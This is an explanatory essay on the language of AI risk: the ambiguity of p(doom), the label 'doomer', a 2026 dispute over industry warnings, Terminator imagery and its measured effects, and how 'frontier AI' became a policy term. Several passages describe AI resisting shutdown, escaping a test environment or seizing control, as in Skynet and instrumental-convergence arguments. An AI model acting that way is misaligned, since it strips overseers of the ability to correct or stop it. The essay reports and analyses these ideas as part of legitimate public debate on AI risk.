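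People differ even more about what "doom" includes. Someone might expect AI to kill 99.999 per cent of humanity and keep the remaining 80,000 or so people alive for study. If "doom" means extinction, this person's p(doom) is close to zero. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an explainer for general readers, notes that some people who give a number mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

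Published lists of estimates usually ignore differences in what is being estimated. For example, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction next to a 25 per cent chance, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". Things can go really badly without everyone dying, so Amodei may well think extinction less likely than Hinton does, even though his figure is higher.

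A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within the next 100 years. The mean answer was about 14 per cent. This is a better question than asking for someone's p(doom) because everyone is answering the same question, though it still combines two outcomes.

### The case against the number

Some of the harshest critics of p(doom) are themselves very worried about AI, and one of them calls p(doom) a "dumb meme". They mainly object that it looks precise but is vague. Listeners who hear "40 per cent" tend to think they have understood, whereas those who hear "I'm worried about AI" know they have learned little and ask for more.

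People who define "doom" differently can appear to disagree when they agree. Suppose two engineers both think that machines will probably take control from humans without killing them. One counts this as doom and puts p(doom) at 90 per cent. The other counts only extinction, says 5 per cent, and adds that building the machines is worth the risk. They will probably argue about whether AI would kill everyone, which neither of them expects, and never discuss whether building the machines is worth losing control.

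Critics also worry about double counting. Suppose a student's own reasoning leads her to 50 per cent, but she hears an expert say 10 and, out of modesty, moves to 30. Someone who then averages the student's 30 with the expert's 10 gets 20, although the two independent opinions average 30. This unintentionally gives the expert's view three-quarters of the weight. One blogger avoids the problem by reporting two figures, 42.22 per cent from his own reasoning and 17.42 per cent once he allows for what other people think. Separating the two is sensible, though the precision to two decimal places is hard to take seriously.

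A single number also hides what somebody has learned. Suppose a pessimist who is 99 per cent sure of doom hears about a promising safety technique and drops to 90 per cent, while an optimist at 1 per cent reads about a model that escaped its test environment and rises to 10 per cent. The pessimist's odds of doom have moved from 99:1 to 9:1 and the optimist's from 1:99 to 1:9, so both have shifted by a factor of 11, in opposite directions. Anyone who asks only for their p(doom) hears 90 per cent from the person who got good news and 10 per cent from the person who got bad news, so it would be more useful to ask what changed their minds.

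The most important objection for policy is that p(doom) treats the future as something to watch, like the weather. Some people give a low number because they expect governments to step in before AI becomes too dangerous. That number sounds like a reason to relax, but they think we will be safe only if somebody acts. They could fix this by giving two numbers, one for a world that slows AI development and one for a world that doesn't.

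Finally, asking people for a p(doom) may make them harder to persuade. Explicit probabilities are strange to most people, and so is the idea that AI might kill everyone, so someone who meets both at once may reject both. Campaigners convinced much of the world that nuclear war and climate change were dangerous without asking everyone for a personal probability.

### What a rough number is good for

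Defenders of p(doom) reply that the alternatives are even vaguer. A climate scientist who is asked how serious climate change is will say "very". An AI researcher may say the same about AI while privately thinking that he and his children will probably die of it. Some researchers who hold that view are cheerful in company and rarely bring it up, but they reveal it when asked for a number.

Liron Shapira, who hosts an online show called *Doom Debates*, has made "What's your P(doom)?" a regular segment. He concedes that arguing over 30 or 70 per cent would be a waste of time if everyone's answer fell between 10 and 90, but more than a third of his guests either reject that range or get stuck on whether such probabilities make sense. He also finds that the policies people favour often follow from their number. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark's figure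 was above 90 per cent and Ball's was below 0.1 per cent, which Shapira thought explained most of their disagreement. But people who dislike regulation might also talk themselves into a low number.

His show also illustrates the vagueness. In one episode, the streamer Destiny knew the segment well enough to chant the question before Shapira could ask it, but he still had to check whether it meant the probability of AI destroying the entire planet. Shapira said it pretty much did, although AI could kill everyone without destroying the planet.

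Defenders of p(doom) don't need much precision from it because, like Yudkowsky with his 1 per cent threshold, they want to know whether the danger is big enough to act on. All five of the forecaster's answers in the table are above that threshold. But someone deciding whether to permit a particular model next year would need to know the outcome and the date, which p(doom) doesn't specify.

### Who counts as a doomer?

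Some people use "doomer" for anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is worth guarding against. Others reserve it for people who think a catastrophe is likely, or for people who are certain of one. The forecaster in the table is a doomer only in the first sense. She thinks we will probably be fine but that a catastrophe is still worth guarding against, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

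In the loosest sense of the word, most AI researchers may be doomers. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Far fewer prominent people are close to certain of doom. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99.99 per cent, but even Yudkowsky and Soares make their prediction conditional in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

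The word "doom" suggests certainty, because doom is inescapable. The reference page *What is "p(doom)"?* has to explain that p(doom) is the probability that a catastrophe happens, not that it is inevitable. An opponent can therefore ridicule the claim that we are certainly doomed and seem to have answered people who only wanted precautions in case of a catastrophe.

Some people in AI safety have urged their colleagues to avoid the label for other reasons. They argue that it turns an opinion that new evidence might change into an identity that people defend, and that it divides everyone into doomers and their enemies. They also object that outsiders chose it and that it sounds like "boomer", which was already a put-down.

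Their suggested replacement, "AI pessimist", is too broad, since it would also fit Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are severe critics of both the AI industry and predictions of doom. Defenders of "doomer" also argue that a political movement needs a short name. Yudkowsky's side gave up on "AI safety" because the term had come to cover too much, and the substitute, "AI notkilleveryoneism", never caught on. Some people in Berkeley's AI safety offices already say "doomer" without malice.

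People called doomers might try to reclaim the word, as British campaigners for women's votes did with "suffragette", which a newspaper had coined to belittle them. But "suffragette" refers to the right the campaigners wanted. Because "doomer" refers to the outcome its targets are trying to prevent, someone who proudly calls herself one still has to explain that she thinks doom is avoidable.

### September 2026

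On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". One critic of p(doom) had recommended almost exactly those words as a plain alternative to the term. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent.

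Hubinger named both the outcome and the period, so his figure was clearer than most, but Axios suggested that insiders and outsiders still heard it differently. Inside a company, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but outsiders compared it to a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. The outsiders' reaction seems reasonable, since an engineer who is deeply unsure whether a plane will crash has good reason to ground it.

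Journalists soon applied the older word "doomsayer". The Information ran the headline *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, although Coxon had warned that AI "could" kill us all. On 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI echoed him.

President Donald Trump answered on 14 September with six social media posts, described in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He called the fear that AI would destroy the world a hoax, compared it to warnings about climate change, and accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel". He also asked why the leaders of an industry would want regulation that could bankrupt them, though they may have sincerely believed their own warnings.

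The posts quoted in the press don't contain the word "doomer". It appears in the headline and text of Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had also used it when he described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the wave of warnings was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season. Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

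Sacks's phrase changes the meaning of "doomer". In Tyler's time, the complaint was that sincere people who worried about doom would start organisations that exaggerated it. Sacks alleged coordination, a stronger claim that needs evidence about who arranged what. Both complaints shift the discussion from whether Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate is right to who funded the warning.

Critics on the left used similar language to make nearly the opposite accusation. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that the warnings are advertising, since a product that could end the world must be worth investing in, whereas Trump thought the companies were inviting bankruptcy. People who dismissed the risk got a label too, "deniers", which Futrelle (2026) used in the headline *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* on the day of Trump's posts.

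Alexander replied to the claim that companies had manufactured the fear as a sales pitch. Most of the researchers in the survey he cites had no company affiliation, and the company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence against that claim, but a weaker answer to Sacks, who also targeted advocacy groups and former officials.

In another reply, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) investigated the accusers, collecting over 10,000 tweets and identifying dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates. Johnston sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, one of which was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". All nine spiked straight after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the industry supports, though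 others had no known ties.

Johnston is an advocate for AI safety. He selected accounts because they were pushing the attacks, so his data can't show what share of all the hostility came from the industry. One would also expect a spike after a post with over 100 million views even if the critics had never spoken to each other. He concedes that the safety groups are well funded too.

### Who kept the words alive?

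Advocates did the most to keep "p(doom)" in use, helped by journalists who like to list famous people's estimates. Opponents did more to keep "doomer" in use, helped by headline writers. These claims rest on examples, because nobody appears to have counted who used each term over the years.

Neither expression was one that early advocates chose and then couldn't abandon. Many alternatives existed, including "risk of extinction", which the 2023 statement used. Tyler's abbreviation gained almost no advantage from being early, since it came from an unpopular critic and remained obscure for more than a decade. After 2023 its use became somewhat self-reinforcing, because newcomers who want to compare their views with Hinton's or Amodei's have to answer the same question. But they can stop using it at any time and say what they think will happen and when, and no law or major institution would have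 to be renamed.

"Doomer" is harder for its targets to get rid of, because their critics choose it. Sacks could easily switch to "AI pessimist", but he has a reason to keep "doomer" because it works as an insult, and that reason has little to do with what anyone wrote on LessWrong in 2010.

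## Terminator imagery and killer robots

People can dismiss a warning about AI by calling the person who gives it a doomer, or by suggesting that the person has watched too many films, especially James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984).

In the film, an American defence network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with armed machines. It sends one of these machines back from 2029 to kill the mother of the future resistance leader. The machine, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, is a metal skeleton covered in living flesh. The 1991 sequel explains that the government put Skynet in charge of strategic defence, where it learned faster and faster and became self-aware at 2.14 one August morning. When its operators panicked and tried to switch it off, it fought back.

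Stories about artificial servants who turn on their makers are much older than the Terminator films. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920. His robots are factory-made workers who look human. They revolt and kill everyone except one builder. One of their leaders wants to be master over people. Skynet has no such ambition in the first two films, which matters when comparing it with real warnings.

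### How well the film fits the warnings

Early advocates such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly described a machine that harms people while pursuing some other goal, such as making paper clips. They relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a machine the same intermediate aims, like gathering resources and staying switched on, because it can't make paper clips if somebody unplugs it.

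| Feature | In the first two films | In the early advocates' warnings | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat | AI harms people because they are in its way | Good, though many viewers remember hatred |
| Self-preservation | Skynet fights back when its operators try to switch it off | Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off | Good |
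| Loss of control | The government hands over its weapons and can't get them back | People can't stop or correct a machine more capable than they are | Good |
| Sudden awakening | Skynet becomes self-aware at a particular minute | AI may improve very quickly, but need not be aware of anything | Partial |
| Bodies | Humanoid machines shoot people | Software could act through networks, factories or human helpers | Poor |
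| Balance of power | People fight back with some success | A superintelligence would outclass them completely | Poor |

People who worry about AI disagree with the Terminator picture most about malice. In a 2018 conversation with Yudkowsky, the writer Sam Harris called the fear of spontaneously malicious machines a "cartoon fear". The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that AI risk doesn't look much like the film, and mocked the idea of robots developing "a deep loathing for humanity".

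*AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022), finds no sign in the films' dialogue that Skynet hates humans. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side. In the second, Skynet attacks after people try to switch it off. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in 2001 that the films' enemy machines didn't have enough personality to be evil Hollywood AIs.

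The dialogue supports skluug, but newspapers print a picture of a metal skull with red eyes. Readers see a humanoid body, which is a poor match for the warnings, and probably infer a hatred that isn't in the script. The picture also leaves out the failed attempt to switch Skynet off, which fits the warnings well. Someone could therefore defend the plot as a comparison and still object to the picture.

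Even the film's plot covers only some of the disasters researchers worry about. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described one in which AI systems seek influence and another in which people gradually lose the ability to steer society. The news site Vox covered both under a headline that said an AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. According to skluug, Vox had taken "influence" to mean persuasion, but Christiano replied that control of the military was a central example of what he meant. The influence-seeking scenario is therefore closer to the film than Vox's readers would have guessed. The gradual scenario, like Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, has no equivalent in the film.

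### Killer robots are a different problem

"Killer robots" usually refers to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners want a treaty to ban them. The early advocates were worried about machines that do things nobody wants, but an autonomous weapon could be terrible even when it works exactly as its army intends. Skynet combines both worries because it's a weapon system that escapes control.

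An article by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who was struck by how much the Terminator films influence the debate on autonomous weapons. He wondered whether we would fear the weapons at all if James Cameron hadn't made the films. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter disagreed with people who blamed campaigners against the weapons for this influence, and wrote that the media and independent bloggers did most of the science-fiction framing.

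The two problems still get mixed up. In October 2026 the Danish newspaper B.T. ran *AI-chefer slog alarm om menneskeheden* (Andersen, 2026), whose headline combined AI bosses' alarm about humanity with the news that AI may control robots within a few years. Below the headline, the newspaper asked whether a "Terminator scenario" was about to arrive, and the picture showed robots at war. A reader could easily conclude that the AI bosses were worried about robot soldiers.

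### Should people who worry about AI use the comparison?

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard was a comparison with the Terminator, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He called this generalising from fictional evidence. A screenwriter chooses events because they make a good film, so the film isn't evidence of what AI will do.

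He also worried about people who know the film is fiction. They may start from it and correct it, first removing the time travel and then perhaps the guns, but they'll probably end up too close to where they started because they never consider most of the enormous number of other possible futures. Sceptics who conclude that AI can't be dangerous because the film is silly are also reasoning from fiction.

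Piper made the more practical objection that if people imagine robots with guns and a lone time traveller when they hear about AI risk, they will find the whole subject ridiculous.

Skluug's case for comparing AI risk to *The Terminator* rests on two claims, that we may eventually build AI more powerful than ourselves and that it may not share our goals. Both are in the film, which most people already know. Skluug argues that advocates who say the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describe machines exterminating humanity, will leave people wondering whether they have misunderstood or whether someone is hiding something. Skluug also thinks it's dishonest to deny a resemblance just because it is embarrassing.

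The other half of skluug's case is that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen. This half is weaker, since writers also need conflict, and The Terminator's use of time travel shows that a premise doesn't have to be plausible to end up in a film.

Skluug's most interesting precedent is asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord recalled that a comet hit Jupiter, the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed, and this coincided with lasting bipartisan support in the United States for work on the threat. But the public had seen a real impact before it saw the films, and Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

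Matthew Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper on the podcast, later took skluug's side. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, he says he has seen both films dozens of times and that AI alignment, the problem of giving machines the right goals, plays a major role in them. He concedes that most people saw them once 20 years ago and remember a time-travelling android who gets into fights. This is a serious problem for the comparison, because listeners may not remember the part about alignment.

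Critics of skluug's post replied that the effect depends on the audience. Engineers and officials, whose jobs reward practical thinking, are probably the most likely to be put off, and advocates particularly need to persuade them.

### What newspapers actually print

By 2018 Yudkowsky was joking that everyone on all sides was annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article about AI. In 2022 a Google engineer said the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Chubb and Çetin (2022), in *We need better AI imagery for better science communication*, reported that the Terminator was the most common image used with this story. They didn't publish a count, and they were advisers to Better Images of AI, a project that campaigns against such pictures.

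Better Images of AI's handbook, *A Guide for Users and Creators* (2023), lists the Terminator among the clichés of stock photography, along with glowing brains and too much blue. According to the project, the handbook came out of a year of workshops and discussions with more than 100 experts.

Pictures in the German press give a different impression. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, examined 818 pictures from articles about AI in six national newspapers and magazines, comparing 2019 with the year after ChatGPT's release. People were the most common subject in both periods, at about 45 per cent of everything pictured, while robots fell from 16 per cent to 7. Some pictures showed several things, so robots appeared in at most about a quarter of the pictures in 2019 and a tenth in the later year.

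The study covered six serious publications, and its coders counted robots in general, so it can't show how often tabloids print pictures of the Terminator. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also cite an automated study of news pictures, which found that robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. The trend may have reversed after ChatGPT's release, when journalists could show a chatbot on a screen, but the two studies looked at different publications.

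An Oxford researcher interviewed in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* compared putting a picture of a robot above an article on language models to putting a pear above an article on apples. But the researcher called the habit understandable because stock image libraries offer editors little else.

### What people have in their heads

In their 2018 review *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter*, the Royal Society and a Cambridge research centre asked why Western stories mostly show aggressive machines like the Terminator, while Japanese fiction more often shows a friend or a tool, such as Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat. The contrast suggests that the technology alone doesn't determine how fiction portrays it.

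Before ChatGPT's release, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain for *Scary Robots*, and 622 of them described AI in their own words. A quarter of these mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction and just two named *The Terminator*. Among those asked about particular hopes and fears, 44 per cent had heard that AI might make computers "more powerful than us". The researchers labelled this "uprising", although the wording doesn't mention violence.

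People with lower incomes and less education were less familiar with the idea (39 per cent against 47). This surprised the researchers, because tabloids often illustrate AI stories with the Terminator. The survey didn't record which newspapers people read, so the result only weakly suggests that the pictures weren't spreading the idea.

The film was much more prominent when researchers asked about the future. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. Many thought of the Terminator first when asked to imagine a very negative future with AI and robots. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted at some point. Eight students said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced him although he had never seen it.

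The two studies are compatible. People think of the film when asked what could go wrong with AI, though they may not when asked what AI is. The Budapest interviewers also asked about robots, which must have made robot films easier to recall.

Most of the students thought science fiction exaggerated real problems, and they typically put its worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Those interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own experience with chatbots, although some thought the new systems made the films seem more plausible.

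### Does the image change anyone's mind?

In the most direct experiment, conducted in March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues randomly assigned 1,936 American adults to combinations of text and pictures (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). The text presented AI as a way to improve lives, as a danger that could end humanity, as both or as neither. The pictures showed virtual assistants, friendly robots or film villains (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and the Avengers robot Ultron), and one group saw no pictures. Participants then rated their support for AI, which the researchers scored from 0 to 4.

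Pictures made no significant difference on their own. They slightly changed the effect of the text, and the combination explained about 1 per cent of the variation in answers. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the villains with the frightening text, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw virtual assistants with the hopeful text. Those two groups differed in both text and pictures, so the half-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of a Terminator picture.

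Carpenter and Kevin Young tested words instead of pictures. They report on the political science site Good Authority that calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" didn't change opinion among the 1,000 Americans they surveyed. Half the participants first answered questions about which science-fiction films and series they had seen. This reminder made no overall difference either, but it strengthened opposition among the heaviest viewers, who were already more hostile to the weapons. Carpenter concluded elsewhere that people fear killer robots because the weapons are frightening, not because of the label.

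A newer experiment suggests that explicit warnings influence readers' views of AI more than writing style does. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans read several pages of articles about AI between January and May 2026, and analysed 815 responses. Articles about catastrophic dangers affected readers' views substantially, while wording that made AI sound human barely affected them. *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace*, which reports an experiment with 314 people, found that accounts of AI controlling humans increased anxiety about losing jobs to AI. Neither experiment tested *The Terminator* or images from it.

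None of these experiments isolates the effect of the Terminator image. Bingaman and colleagues combined it with Ultron and showed it once, to people who had never used ChatGPT, and nobody appears to have repeated their test. A single picture probably does little to change someone's opinion. Decades of such pictures might do more, but a short experiment can't detect that.

### The same film as warning and as joke

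There were plenty of examples of both uses in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, the day Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026) told readers that "we are not living in the plot of The Terminator". The Daily News' *Will AI destroy humanity?* (2026), a column in a Michigan newspaper, recalled that Skynet gets control of America's nuclear weapons. It called AI apocalypses implausible, partly because people who have seen how the film ends are unlikely to be so foolish.

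If this argument is right, the film has helped keep us safe, so the argument is an odd reason to laugh at people who cite the film as a warning. It also covers only one route to disaster, because a machine that could break into computer systems wouldn't need anyone to hand over the weapons.

Three weeks later Нестеренко (2026), in *Пророцтво «Термінатора»*, an article for a Ukrainian television channel, described the film as a harsh warning to future generations and said that its scenario was rapidly coming true. The Serbian journalist Momčilović (2026), in *AI možda neće uništiti čovečanstvo kao u "Terminatoru"*, used the film as a contrast, writing in the headline that AI might not destroy humanity as in the film and promising ten scenarios that experts fear. Euronews, in the Russian-language *Сценарий «Терминатора»* (2026), asked how realistic the "Terminator scenario" was. All three journalists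 could assume their readers knew the story.

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble a film. Their interviews make this plausible, since students who thought the danger was a century or more away had little reason to worry about it now. But Vicsek and Pinter didn't test whether the resemblance to a film caused anyone to dismiss a particular warning.

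### An image the early advocates didn't choose

The Terminator meets the test that alternatives were available. Editors could have used photographs of people and computers, as the German editors mostly did. Those who wanted a film image could have used HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which kills astronauts because their plan to disconnect it threatens its mission. HAL fits the early advocates' warnings better because it has no humanoid body.

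The image also predates the early advocates' warnings. The Terminator came out 18 years before Bostrom defined existential risk. Yudkowsky was complaining about the comparison by 2007 and was still doing so in 2018. If a few early advocates had controlled how people pictured AI risk, this is one of the first images they would have got rid of.

Reinforcement of this imagery is fairly easy to find. Stock libraries sell pictures of robots because editors buy them, and editors buy them because the libraries have little else. The film's title is also useful shorthand. About a third of the Budapest students referred to a well-known work instead of describing a future, and expected the interviewer to understand. This is an example of the coordination Pierson describes.

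How hard it is to drop the robot imagery depends on who is trying. The German editors published more than four times as many AI pictures in the later period and still cut the share of robots by more than half, so changing the pictures can't have been very hard. Advocates have a harder job, because their listeners remember *The Terminator* even when nobody mentions it. Advocates who are asked whether AI risk is like the film can say yes and risk ridicule, or say no and have to explain why so much of the plot sounds similar.

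## "Frontier AI": from a loose adjective to a term in law

Lawmakers who wanted rules for the most capable AI models needed more sober language than "doom" or Skynet, and since 2023 many have chosen the term "frontier AI". It now has several official definitions, which differ in which models they cover.

### Who said it first?

In October 2023 the British government was preparing a summit on the risks of frontier AI. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained on Twitter that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda, and wrote that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, asked for his source.

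The exchange prompted the linguist Brigitte Nerlich to look for early uses of the phrase, and she reported her findings in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023). The Oxford English Dictionary had no entry for "frontier AI", but its first example of "frontier technology" is a 1955 remark about guided missiles. In the news database Nexis, Nerlich found hundreds of articles that called AI the next or final frontier, but "frontier AI" itself didn't appear until about 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted researchers to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues". In April, *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading the way on "frontier AI research such as deep learning".

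Academic papers show a similar pattern. In the database Scopus, Nerlich found only nine papers that mentioned "frontier AI" and three that mentioned "frontier artificial intelligence". Chinese researchers wrote the earliest of each in 2019, one about medicine and the other about finance. The finance paper counted expert systems as a frontier technology, although they were decades old. Translation may explain some of these examples, since *qianyan*, a common Chinese word for the forefront of a field, often becomes "frontier" in English. The adjective was loose praise for up-to-date research and didn't imply that the research was dangerous.

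Stilgoe was therefore wrong about who coined the phrase, but OpenAI did help give it its modern meaning. On 6 July 2023 Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began inside Bostrom's institute in Oxford, published *Frontier AI Regulation* with many co-authors. The paper defined frontier models as very capable foundation models that might have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this was the first proper definition. A few of the co-authors worked at OpenAI, which also put the paper on its website. Stilgoe's broader complaint, that the industry had too much influence over the summit, doesn't depend on who used the phrase first.

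### From a paper to a summit in four months

Four days after the paper, Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager published a blog post with a slightly different definition. The capabilities they had in mind included designing chemical weapons, mass-producing persuasive disinformation and evading human control.

On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this excludes every existing model, because none can exceed the best of them.

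The British government used both meanings in quick succession. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September it had renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce and explained the new name with a definition that closely followed the July blog post, including its reference to dangerous capabilities. A month later, the Government Office for Science's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) gave the government's "chosen definition", which covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition no longer included danger, although danger was still the reason for holding a summit.

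The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration. The declaration used the "match or exceed" wording but also covered specialised systems that could cause harm. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain as a global leader in coordinating AI safety efforts, but Anderljung had helped to supply the summit's vocabulary, so he isn't a neutral judge.

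By then the phrase sounded far more dramatic than in 2018. According to EUI's *Frontier AI power and the public interest*, officials behind the summit and a parallel G7 initiative presented frontier AI as bringing humanity to a turning point. The Institute for the Future of Work, which held its own event on how AI was changing jobs, referred to the "x-risk" (existential risk) of "god-like" frontier AI. Nerlich saw no such language in the early examples.

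### Most advanced or most dangerous?

The two meanings classify some models differently. Suppose a small company spends $10 million training a model on the answers of a much larger and more expensive one. The new model is two years behind the leaders and poor at hacking, but it can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Anderljung and his co-authors would call it a frontier model, but it doesn't meet the definition the government chose for the summit.

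Suppose a large company spends a billion dollars building the world's best model at law, mathematics and translation. Thorough tests show that it can't help anyone make weapons or break into computers, and that it stays under its developer's control. It would be a frontier model by the summit definition but not by Anderljung's. OpenAI's GPT-2 was a similar case. It was among the most advanced language models of 2019, but it was far too weak to help anyone design a chemical weapon.

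The meanings coincide only if dangerous capabilities are confined to the best current models. New dangers may well appear in those models first, but cheaper models catch up. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 guide for people who talk to governments about extreme risks, warns that models behind the frontier may also become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that more people, and more kinds of people, will have access to them.

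Mixing the meanings also leads to bad arguments. "Frontier models are dangerous" is true by definition if "frontier" means dangerous, but needs evidence about particular models if it means most advanced. Someone could easily defend the claim in the first sense and then use it to justify rules for models that are frontier only in the second.

Three other terms were available, each with a different emphasis. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, compares two of them with "frontier AI". "General-purpose AI" stresses the range of tasks a model can do. "Foundation model" stresses its place in the supply chain, as a base for other companies' products. "Frontier AI" is relative, so a model may no longer qualify when a better one comes out. The guide adds "advanced AI", which is free of jargon but doesn't specify how advanced a model has to be.

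"General-purpose AI" and "foundation model" would both cover the nerve-agent model and the harmless one, so neither term separates the leading models from the rest or the dangerous models from the safe ones. Lawmakers who want rules for only a handful of companies have to add something. One person quoted in the guide liked having a term like "high-risk systems" for talking specifically about danger, but EU lawmakers were already using "high-risk" for things like software that screens job applicants. Similarly, Anderljung and his co-authors avoided "general-purpose AI" because the EU was using it in its draft AI Act. A term that one law has taken is less useful to everybody else, which is the kind of constraint Page described.

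### A flattering name

In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that the metaphor itself does harm. They recall that in 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner used the western frontier to explain nearly everything about American life. From the 1980s, historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick instead described it as white settlers' justification for taking what they wanted. Sanders and Schneier conclude that the idea of a frontier has offered "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation", and that it could do so again.

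Sanders and Schneier compare AI companies, which train models on copyrighted work without knowing whether courts will allow it, to California's gold miners, who trespassed on public land in the 1840s and then staked private claims to what they found there. Sanders and Schneier also note that OpenAI paid Kenyan workers little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, including descriptions of murder and child abuse. They worry that Americans who see AI as their next frontier will feel exempt from other people's rules and slide into an arms race with China.

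The parallels are good evidence that some AI companies behave like prospectors, but weaker evidence that the word "frontier" encourages them to. Sanders and Schneier mention that Uber ignored local taxi laws, and it's hard to believe that a different metaphor would have stopped the company. They also mention the Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose founders used the same metaphor for an organisation that defends civil liberties. Wan Gang was presumably not thinking of the Wild West. The metaphor's effect will remain a guess until somebody runs a survey comparing how people react to "frontier AI" and "advanced AI".

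Other critics go further and want people to stop using the term. The best-known example is Gina Helfrich's commentary in the journal *AI and Ethics*, *The harms of terminology*. Helfrich urges readers in the subtitle to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". Schuett cites Helfrich in one sentence acknowledging that the term has critics, but keeps using it.

A more practical complaint is that the name suits the companies it describes. A list of frontier developers is also a list of the world's best AI companies, so being on it is a compliment. The four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum probably wouldn't have chosen a name that called their models dangerous. Nerlich compares the phrase to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, because "frontier" can suggest either pioneering work or a threat to humanity. The guide warns that people who use the industry's favourite term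 may seem friendlier to the industry than they are.

Defenders reasonably answer that the word also singles companies out for special duties. OpenAI published the 2023 paper on frontier regulation, but a year later it opposed SB 1047, the California bill on frontier models. Small companies arguably gained more from the term, because lawmakers could use it to exempt them. The word also appeals to politicians in Washington, at least Democrats, according to the guide, which cites John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the proposed Endless Frontier Act. "Superintelligence", by contrast, sounds like science fiction to many people. Campaigners who want the companies regulated might be happy to call them pioneers if that gets a law passed.

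### How the word got into the rules

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Schuett uses that document's definition of frontier models, as those that match or exceed the most advanced. He adopted it within 15 months of co-writing the July 2023 blog post that defined frontier models by danger, and he calls the two definitions "similar".

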